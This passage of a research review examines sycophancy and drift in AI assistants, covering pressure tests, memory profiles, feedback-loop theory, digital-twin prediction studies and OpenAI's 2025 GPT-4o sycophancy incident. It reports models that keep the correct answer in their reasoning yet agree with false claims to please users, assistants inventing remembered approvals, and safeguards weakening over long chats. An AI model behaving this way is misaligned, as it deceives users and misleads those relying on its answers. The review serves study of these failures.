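| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model did not give the correct answer even at the start.

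These totals can only rise with time because a conversation ends at the first collapse, so the rate of collapse among the remaining conversations is more informative. Of Claude Sonnet 5's conversations about false claims that had not collapsed by the end of turn 5, about a third collapsed in the next five turns. Of those that lasted to turn 20, only 7% collapsed in the last five turns. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures are 27% and 17%. If constant pressure gradually weakened the models' resistance, the later rates should be higher. Some weakening could still occur without showing in these rates, because the claims that a model has the most trouble defending drop out first.

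The scores within each conversation also suggest that many collapses are sudden. Tang and colleagues found that a falling score did not reliably predict a collapse. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro still held the correct position at full strength at turn 9 but collapsed at turn 12. Some models weakened and then recovered. Monitoring these conversations for a gradual decline would therefore have missed many collapses and raised false alarms when models recovered.

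When the models' written reasoning was available, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and question type. In its reasoning about the traffic lights, DeepSeek called agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models knew better and chose to please the user. A model's written reasoning may not fully show what produces its answer, but these cases look more like the assistant that predicts the owner's refusal and pays anyway than like one that has lost track of the facts.

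The test also records damage that falls short of collapse. After a simulated user brought up the stereotype that Vietnamese people are thieves, one model replied that travellers didn't need to believe everyone in the country was out to get them, but should act as if they did. Tang and colleagues did not count this as a collapse, because the model never asserted the stereotype, but they flagged it separately as discriminatory advice. A series of replies like this would be drift in the full sense, with each reply slightly easier to defend than the behaviour it leads to.

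The simulated user's skill strongly affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false claims within five turns of adaptive pressure, but on 20% when Tang and colleagues used Hong and colleagues' fixed script. Emotional appeals weakened the models' position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering. Claude Sonnet 5 played this user and also judged the replies, including its own. A human annotator who labelled 100 replies agreed with its verdicts on 88.

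### Memory and user profiles

Information an assistant has about its user, from earlier conversations or a stored profile, is a more common source of pressure than a user insisting for 25 turns that traffic lights weigh cars.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages from invented users with detailed profiles, most of them containing a claim that a good assistant should question. They gave each message to 14 models and changed only the text that came before it. The measure was inappropriate agreement, meaning that the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. These are the average changes compared with no added text:

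| Text before the user's message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

The long conversations contained 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Length alone made the models slightly less agreeable, while a one-paragraph profile of the user had the largest effect. Sycophancy appeared in the first answer after the model received the profile, so it did not need time to build up. A profile of someone else made little difference, but a long personal conversation with someone else did increase agreement.

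The effect of the profile faded as more text came between it and the question. This fading may not help much in products with a memory feature. If the software inserts the profile at the start of every new chat, the user often gets the effect at its strongest.

All 14 models became more agreeable when given the profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% of those that showed a lot. An owner who dislikes bad news may therefore hear less of it from her assistant from the first day.

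*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversation histories from real people. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked GPT 4.1 Mini everyday questions in one continuous conversation, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

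Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversation raised this rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, which already gave sycophantic answers 73% of the time without history. For these three models, the full conversation had a much smaller effect than the profile, perhaps because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversation raised the rate by 25 points and the profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

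The two studies found opposite effects of irrelevant text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, while Jain and colleagues found that conversations with no personal content increased it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used different models, texts and measures, any of which could explain the difference. Llama 4 Scout produced nonsense after some of the long conversations, and Jain and colleagues had to exclude more than a third of the students' histories for that model.

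Jain and colleagues also tested whether models adapt political explanations to a user's views. The students rated how well two models had guessed their politics, then how closely each explanation matched their own opinions. An interaction history made the explanations more similar to a student's views only if the model had guessed those views correctly. For personal advice, how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how much it flattered them.

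Better predictors may not cause fewer problems. If the owner asks whether she was wrong to pay Hartley late, an assistant with a poor model of her may reassure her simply because having her profile prompts it to be personal. An assistant with a good model may also predict exactly which excuse she will accept, which could make its reassurance more convincing.

Stored memories can also cause errors. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions about things the user never told the assistant, to test whether it pretends to remember them. For example, a user might say, "I approved the courier's new price in March," and the assistant might agree although its records contain no such approval. If it then saves the exchange, it will find a record of an approval the next time it checks.

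### How a conversation can feed on itself

The courier's price is a small case of a feedback loop that several researchers suspect behind drift. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, gives the most detailed account of it. Yao separates the literal meaning of a message, called signal A, from what the system infers about the person from the surrounding context, called signal B. If a user writes that they have spent three hours on an error in some code, the literal message is only a report. The system infers that the user is frustrated and wants help. The loop then runs as follows:

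1. The system reads the new message and uses the earlier conversation to infer what the person wants.
2. It chooses a way of responding that fits this inference and is likely to keep the person talking.
3. The person reacts to the reply, often by accepting it or adding personal details.
4. Both the reply and the reaction stay in the conversation, where the system treats them as evidence for its next inference.

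As the conversation grows, the system draws more of its evidence from its own earlier guesses and gives less weight to the latest message. Yao's main example is an invented scene in which an exhausted office worker repeatedly refuses to write a report at midnight. The assistant has learned that the worker fears losing the job. It treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report, until the worker gives in. The worker and the assistant then both take the finished report as proof that the assistant was right.

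Such a loop can make an assistant confident without evidence. Suppose the payments assistant is 60% sure that the owner likes to pay couriers early. It pays one early, hears no complaint and treats her silence as 1.5 times more likely if she approves than if she doesn't. After ten early payments without a complaint, it is 99% sure. If she never looked at the payments, her silence was not evidence of approval, but the assistant now has little reason to ask her.

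People who dislike how the system interprets them may also stop using it. Yao points out that those who remain will keep refining its responses through their feedback. A company that surveys only its current users could then see satisfaction rise even if the system had become no better at understanding people in general.

Yao distinguishes two kinds of drift. Structural drift would occur even with an ideal user who has no emotions, has clear goals, and updates their beliefs perfectly on whatever they hear. Real-world drift also includes the effects of everything an actual person brings to the conversation. The evidence for structural drift comes from a mathematical simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which even a perfectly rational user could gradually come to believe something false. Yao calls this the lower limit of the drift that would occur in practice.

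The paper argues from its invented scene and other people's work, and does not measure drift. The step from the simulation to a lower limit on users' drift is also weak. Chandra and colleagues' result is about a user's beliefs moving away from the facts, whereas Yao defines alignment drift as a system's answers moving away from the user's message. Real users could also drift less than the ideal user because they get bored, ask a friend or refuse to change their minds.

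Existing experiments test only parts of the loop in which the system and the person change each other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues held the user's message fixed and changed the history, which directly tests whether the history affects the answer. But they wrote the history in advance, so the models' replies never shaped it. Tang and colleagues let each reply affect the next message, but they instructed their simulated user never to be persuaded.

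### A simulated society

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a mathematical simulation, with no language models, in which both people and their AI assistants can change. The simulation has 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, and runs for 10,000 steps. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, and a similar list represents the values that best suit society at the time. These ideal values change slowly and sometimes jump.

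At each step, a person's values $V$ move towards the ideal values $E$ and also towards the assistant's model of the person, $M$. The assistant meanwhile updates its model towards the person's current values. Leaving out random changes and the influence of neighbours, the rules are

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + w(E_t - V_t) + \alpha(M_t - V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t)$$

where $w$ is how quickly the person learns from society, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant influences the person, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant learns. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this use of the term is unusual. It mainly measures influence.

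Because the assistant learns from the past, it pulls the person back towards values they are leaving behind. If the ideal values move steadily at speed $v$, the person ends up trailing them by a constant distance:

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

With the default settings, this distance is 0.08, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 increases it to 0.2. But the distance between the person and the assistant's model is always $v/\lambda$, or 0.02, however strong the influence. A person who checked the assistant's predictions against her own judgement would find the same small error every time, while both of them fell further behind the world.

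The drift in this model is gradual and then levels off. To simulate a sudden change in society, Tomašev and colleagues moved the ideal values a long way at step 30 of a shorter run. People with weakly influential assistants soon adapted, but those with strongly influential ones were still far from the new values when the run ended at step 150, and they kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this lock-in. For a single person and assistant with the default settings, though, the equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves about every 90 steps under the stronger influence and every 30 under the weaker. The strongly influenced people would therefore adapt too, but long after the run had ended.

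An assistant that learns faster does less harm. If $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 with the other settings unchanged, the person's distance from the ideal values falls from 0.08 to about 0.05. In a further version of the model, sycophancy increases the harm because it hides the assistant's outdated picture of the person, so people keep using the assistant.

The simulation's main result is close to being one of its assumptions. The assistant can only pull people towards their past values, and the ideal values are right by definition, so when the ideal values move steadily, more influence has to make people worse off. If society became crueller, an assistant that held people back from that change would count as harmful in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty. They chose the strength of the assistant's influence rather than estimating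 it from people's behaviour, so the results can't show how large the effect would be in a real population.

### Longer tasks and real people

Most of these experiments use a long text rather than a long task. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can read at once and from whether information survives between sessions, three things that researchers often confuse. The payments assistant may make 50 decisions a day for a year but read only a short summary of the owner's preferences each time. Its errors could then come from the software that writes the summary, and a test with a 32,000-token conversation would not find them. Chen and colleagues report that the surrounding software, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an AI system can complete. They also warn that a single pass-or-fail result at the end becomes less informative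 as a task gets longer, so a study of drift in the assistant would have to check decisions along the way.

A more basic limitation is that the users are simulated. They reveal facts on a schedule or defend a false belief to the end. A real person may accept a correct answer on the second turn, and then the next 23 challenges never happen. They may also accept a wrong answer and stop objecting, which is the kind of change that the courier's slowly rising price would cause. No simulated user in these tests gradually came to accept worse service.

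Few studies follow real people for as long as two weeks. Jain and colleagues followed students for that long, but they compared answers with and without the students' whole history, so their results don't show whether sycophancy rose steadily or appeared after the first few messages. To find out, researchers could ask a copy of each person's assistant the same test questions every week, which would keep the test out of the history. They would also need to ask the people the same questions each week and compare them with people whose assistants had no memory. Otherwise, if an assistant's answers grew closer to its user's opinions, researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant had learned those opinions or influenced them.

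## Studies that compare predictions with the people predicted

Some researchers ask real people questions, have a model predict each person's answers, and compare the two. Most experiments on drift instead use simulated users, who have no opinions of their own for a model to get wrong. Comparing predictions with real people's answers is the most direct test of Christiano's hope that even a rough model of a person would be good enough. The results depend heavily on how the researchers score a prediction.

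### Right on average and wrong about individuals

Suppose five owners of small firms rate, from 0 to 10, how acceptable it is to pay a supplier a week late. Three predictors guess their ratings:

| | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Owner 5 | Average | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | |
| Predictor A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Predictor B | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4.8 |
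| Predictor C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 1.0 |

A and B both predict the average exactly but are wrong about four of the five owners. B also reproduces the spread of opinion, but it predicts that the strictest owner is the most relaxed. An assistant acting for these owners would do best with C, even though C gets the average wrong and predicts no individual rating exactly.

Researchers score individual accuracy in several ways. They may count exact matches, which puts C last. They may divide the typical miss by the length of the scale and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.76 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.90 for C. They may also calculate the correlation across people, which shows whether the predictor ranks the owners correctly and is 1 for C and −1 for B.

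Studies can also calculate correlation across questions, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. Nearly everyone thinks fraud is worse than lateness, so a predictor that gave the same answers for everyone could still correlate strongly with each person's answers.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests how well models predict the distribution of answers to European surveys. On new questions, about 3.3% of Claude Opus 5.5's predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. For a small model that the researchers built to run on a laptop, the figure was 4.7%. Either model might be accurate enough for polling, where only the group's answers matter, but neither figure measures how well a model predicts a particular person's answers.

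### A person's own consistency as a ceiling

People don't always answer the same question the same way. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. Presumably some had changed their minds and others had never held a firm view. A predictor can't be expected to match every answer if the person wouldn't, so researchers often divide its accuracy by the person's self-consistency. With a self-consistency of 79.5%, a predictor that is right 70% of the time would score 88%.

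The owner's consistency with herself is only an approximate ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. Suppose she approves a certain kind of bill 90% of the time, depending on her mood. If someone asks her twice, she gives the same answer with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. But a predictor that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time.

Dividing accuracy by self-consistency also makes weak predictors look good. In Park and colleagues' sample, predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone was right 59.3% of the time. That is 75% of the participants' self-consistency rate of 79.5%, although the method uses no information about individuals. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a predictor closes.

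### Simulations of named individuals

In the first version of their study, in 2024, Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person and asked it to answer as that person would. The simulations reached 85% of people's self-consistency on the General Social Survey. The researchers have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 and removing survey questions that overlapped with the interview:

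| Information about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

The demographic simulation closes only about 5% of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and how consistently participants repeat their own answers. A simulation given both the interview and the survey answers closes two thirds of that gap. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

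A group based mainly at Columbia University got a much less encouraging result. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, had collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people, so that others could build "digital twins", language models prompted to answer as a particular person. In an early test, the twins reached 88% of people's self-consistency. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. They compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes, using GPT-4.1 and the accuracy score based on the typical miss:

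| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means the twin missed by about one and a half points on a scale from 1 to 7. Giving the twin hundreds of the person's answers did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it the person's age, income, politics and other basic facts. The answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 is low. If ratings follow a bell curve, a twin with that correlation can tell which of two people gave the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

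The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average was only about as accurate as the average of about ten randomly chosen people would be.

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a baseline model given no information about the person. Their simulations based on demographics had the same fault as the Columbia twins, but those based on interview and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the baseline model 64%.

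The two studies use different scores, and a newer model may explain part of the gap between their results, although Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, with modest results at best. The difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answer about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The Columbia studies asked about matters less closely related to anything the twins had on record. The owner's assistant will face both kinds of question. It can predict her view of late fees from years of bills, but predicting her response to a competitor's unprecedented offer to buy half the firm is more like answering a Columbia question.

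### Survey answers and choices about money

Most of these comparisons concern what people say, but Park and colleagues also had their participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Adding a person's interview and survey answers didn't make the simulations better at predicting these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with only demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and those with the interview and survey answers were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. People's choices two weeks later differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so there was room for more accurate predictions.

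The simulations with the most information also tracked the differences between people less closely than the simulations with only demographic facts. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview records how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The simulated players chose options closer to the most profitable ones than real players did. Another model, trained on other participants' choices, contributed too much to others instead.

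A business owner might tell an interviewer that she always puts loyal suppliers first, then switch to a cheaper supplier in a bad month. An assistant that models her judgement could be meant to predict either what she says or what she does. A high score on survey questions shows only that it can predict what she says.

### Moral judgements and small changes of wording

Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Because the correlation is across scenarios, it mainly shows that the model gave worse ratings to the acts that people, on average, rated worse. It doesn't show whether the model could predict any one person's verdict.

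Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios were also too familiar, because they resembled text the model had trained on. They took 30 of them and changed a few words, or even a single letter, in a way that altered the meaning. They then randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the changed versions, from −4 for extremely unethical to +4 for extremely ethical, and gave both to four models. These are three of the scenarios, with the average ratings before and after the change:

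| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully*, then *rightfully*, convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to *shame*, then *shave*, him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats*, then *rats* | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

Over all 30 scenarios, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur, a model that other researchers trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. The models' correlations with people were all at least 0.97 on the original scenarios but ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 on the changed ones.

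Repeating the question would not have exposed the error. GPT-4o-mini rated each scenario ten times, and its ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners hardly varied, although they were about five points from the human average. A system that asks a person only when its own answers vary would not have asked about this scenario. The equivalent for the payments assistant is a request to "pay the Hartley invoice again" that looks almost exactly like the 60 earlier requests to pay Hartley.

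The four models are much weaker than current ones, and a current model would probably notice the word "rightfully". Schröder and colleagues also wrote the changes to make models fail, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The more lasting lesson is that a near-perfect score on familiar cases was a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. Similarly, the Columbia twins tended, as people do, to stay with the option the experimenters had preselected in a classic experiment, but they did not behave like people in a new experiment on the same tendency.

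Models can also be too sensitive to wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models reversed more than a fifth of their verdicts on moral dilemmas when the researchers shifted the story's perspective. Changes meant to influence the verdict reversed roughly a tenth. A reversal isn't always a mistake, since a retelling may sway people too. Researchers can check this by showing people both versions, as Schröder and colleagues did.

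In another kind of study, people rate a model's moral reasoning. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans judged GPT-4o's reasoning slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. But people can admire advice that differs from what they would have decided. An assistant that refuses to pay every doubtful bill, and explains its refusals very well, might earn the owner's respect and still be wrong about which ones she would have paid.

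### Predicting what a patient would choose

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors in most American states turn to a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to make the treatment decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates do this. The studies gave 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates a total of 151 hypothetical scenarios, such as a long coma after a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than those the law assigned by default, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

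Surrogates' accuracy varies widely between scenarios. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which it averaged 63% but ranged from 17% to 97%. A coin toss would be right half the time, so 17% accuracy means that nearly all the surrogates made the same mistake. The paper also lists a smaller study in which earlier discussion was associated with better predictions.

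Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a simple rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were probably easier than the full set.

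Newer predictors do about as well as relatives, or somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and even a model that used only demographic data predicted people's wishes better than their partners did. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports 70.5% accuracy for GPT-4, but that figure may not describe real patients, because *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to describe the same project, says its 50 patients were synthetic and derived from real patients' choices.

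The accuracy of these predictions may have a fairly low limit, because according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could predict. If so, some of the errors that researchers attribute to surrogates may be patients changing their minds. Models can change too. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the values of 12 models from their decisions on 50 clinical cases and concluded that such values are specific to a version of a model. A rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol supported this conclusion. A hospital that had compared one version's predictions with its patients' preferences would have to repeat the comparison after an update.

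### The same accuracy with different victims

Accuracy counts every error equally, a flaw that harm-aware accuracy is meant to correct in reward models. In medicine, two predictors with the same accuracy can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose 75 out of 100 patients would refuse life support in a permanent coma and 25 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right 75% of the time, but it is wrong about every patient who wants treatment. Relatives who predict correctly for three quarters of each group are also right 75% of the time, but they would recognise about 19 of the 25 patients who want treatment. They would also have doctors treat about 19 patients who would have refused.

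Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each error does. Unwanted treatment can cause great suffering, but doctors can usually stop it later. If they wrongly withhold life support, the patient dies. This difference can affect decisions only if the predictor gives a probability and someone decides how high it must be before doctors act on it. Christiano's 1% filter would block nearly every decision to withhold treatment from these patients. When a decision is blocked, the payments assistant can phone the owner, but here there is nobody to phone, so blocking means continuing treatment that most of the patients would have refused.

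People therefore have to be consulted in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest asking them, while they are well, whether they would want a relative or a statistical prediction to guide their treatment. The researchers also suggest giving the prediction to the relative as additional evidence but leaving the decision to the relative, so that a relative who knows of an unusual wish can still speak up.

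All of these accuracy figures come from hypothetical questions to people who were able to answer. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes an attempt to test predictions on data from actual patients at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Ahmad, the researcher in charge, says he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. He hopes for an accuracy of about two thirds. If doctors acted on such predictions, the test would miss the worst errors, because patients who died after the system wrongly predicted that they would refuse treatment could not report the mistake. Patients treated against their wishes might recover and say so. Measured accuracy might therefore be higher than real accuracy, and retraining on the survivors' answers would not fix the problem.

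### Whose values the predictor misses

Coverage can be partial in two ways. Suppose each of 100 owners has ten values that matter to how her firm pays its bills. A predictor that omits the same value for every owner covers 90% of the 1,000 values, and so does one that represents 90 owners perfectly and ten not at all. In the first case, every owner's assistant misses one value, and the developer may receive enough complaints to notice. In the second, most owners are happy, and the developer may dismiss the other ten as difficult customers.

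The Columbia twins got some things wrong about people in general. Their answers showed more knowledge than real people have, for example of the fees that companies charge, and better reasoning. They also expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less objection to algorithms that screen job applicants. Their answers correlated less with those of real people on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. An assistant with these faults would tend to predict that its owner is better informed and more agreeable than she is, and might predict, for example, that she had understood a surcharge she had never noticed.

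The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues note that earlier research had found that language models reflect the opinions of some demographic groups poorly. Giving each twin hundreds of the person's own answers did not solve this problem.

Using their newer model, Park and colleagues found that more personal information usually narrowed such gaps. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education was 6.9 percentage points with demographic facts alone and 2.7 with the interview and survey answers. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. People's self-consistency also differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so predictions for some groups may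 be less accurate partly because their members answer less consistently. A fair comparison has to measure accuracy for each group against that group's own consistency.

More data won't help if the records are uneven. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often say too little about the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. The paper attributes this to cultural differences in what people want and to historical mistrust. A predictor trained on these orders couldn't distinguish a patient who wants every treatment from one who never trusted a doctor enough to discuss the matter, because neither has an order.

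People with unusual values are the hardest to predict, because they may be rare in every group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes predictors fitted to the individual, partly because predictions based on a population fail such people. An individual predictor could help a patient who has written about what she wants. It would help the owner of the firm less if no record mentions her feud, a case like Yudkowsky's ten barrels.

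Reward models can omit people even when the data include them, because they usually give each answer one score for everyone. Suppose the company behind the payments assistant asks 40 bookkeepers what to do about a disputed bill. Twenty-six would pay it and query it afterwards, and 14 would hold it until the dispute is over. Under the formula that developers use to fit reward models, the best fit gives paying a lead of

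$$\ln\frac{26}{14} \approx 0.62$$

and correctly predicts that 65% of bookkeepers prefer to pay. But training a policy on these scores doesn't preserve the 65%. If the policy starts out choosing each option half the time, and the penalty for moving away from that start has a strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of paying by $e^{0.62/0.1}$, or nearly 500. It pays 99.8% of the time, so the view of 35% of the bookkeepers has almost disappeared from the assistant's behaviour.

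The reward model would give exactly the same scores if all 40 bookkeepers were undecided and each chose to pay 65% of the time. Always paying would then be a reasonable compromise that nobody minded much. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors likewise doesn't show whether they firmly disagreed or were all unsure. Asking each bookkeeper again would distinguish the two cases. Undecided bookkeepers would repeat their earlier choice only about 55% of the time, while those with settled views would nearly always repeat it. If their views were settled, the company would know that it needed two versions of the assistant, or one that asks each owner which practice she follows.

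## What deployed systems have shown

Most experiments on drift use simulated users, whereas people who use deployed systems have something at stake, and no researcher has told them how to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some data on how people use their products. These data seldom show what a user would have done without the chatbot, so they are better evidence of what happens than of why it happens.

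### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

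A small example shows how harmless changes can combine this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. Suppose three separate changes each raise the weight on thumbs by ten percentage points. With any one of them, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. With all three, thumbs make up 40% of the total and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

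OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. The model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who chatted with the model thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their impressions because the A/B test users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

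OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model had therefore been in use for roughly three days before the first correction. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

This is close to what Christiano expected of large errors. People noticed, and the developer corrected the mistake within days. But several circumstances made the error easy to notice and fix. The change was sudden, so users could compare Friday's answers with Wednesday's. It affected everyone at once, and OpenAI still had the old version. If the company had introduced the same flattery over twenty updates, each A/B test would have compared the new version with a slightly less flattering one, and the test users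 might well have liked each change. Restoring the old model also didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice that weekend.

It is less clear what the system got wrong about its users. Test users liked the new version, so the thumbs signal may have predicted their clicks quite well. But a click records a judgement made in a second or two. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

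OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, which fills one known gap in coverage, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. The latter promise matters more for errors that nobody has thought to test for, because it gives some weight to an expert who can say only that a model feels wrong.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged a problem that is harder to notice. ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. When someone first mentions suicide, ChatGPT might correctly direct them to a hotline, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

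Such an answer is a salient misprediction, but usually only the user reads it, and the user may be in no state to object. Unlike GPT-4o's flattery, it also does not appear in everyone's chats on the same weekend. OpenAI also describes a milder error. If a person who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock, ChatGPT might take this as play and ask curious questions. These could subtly reinforce the belief even though no single question looks harmful.

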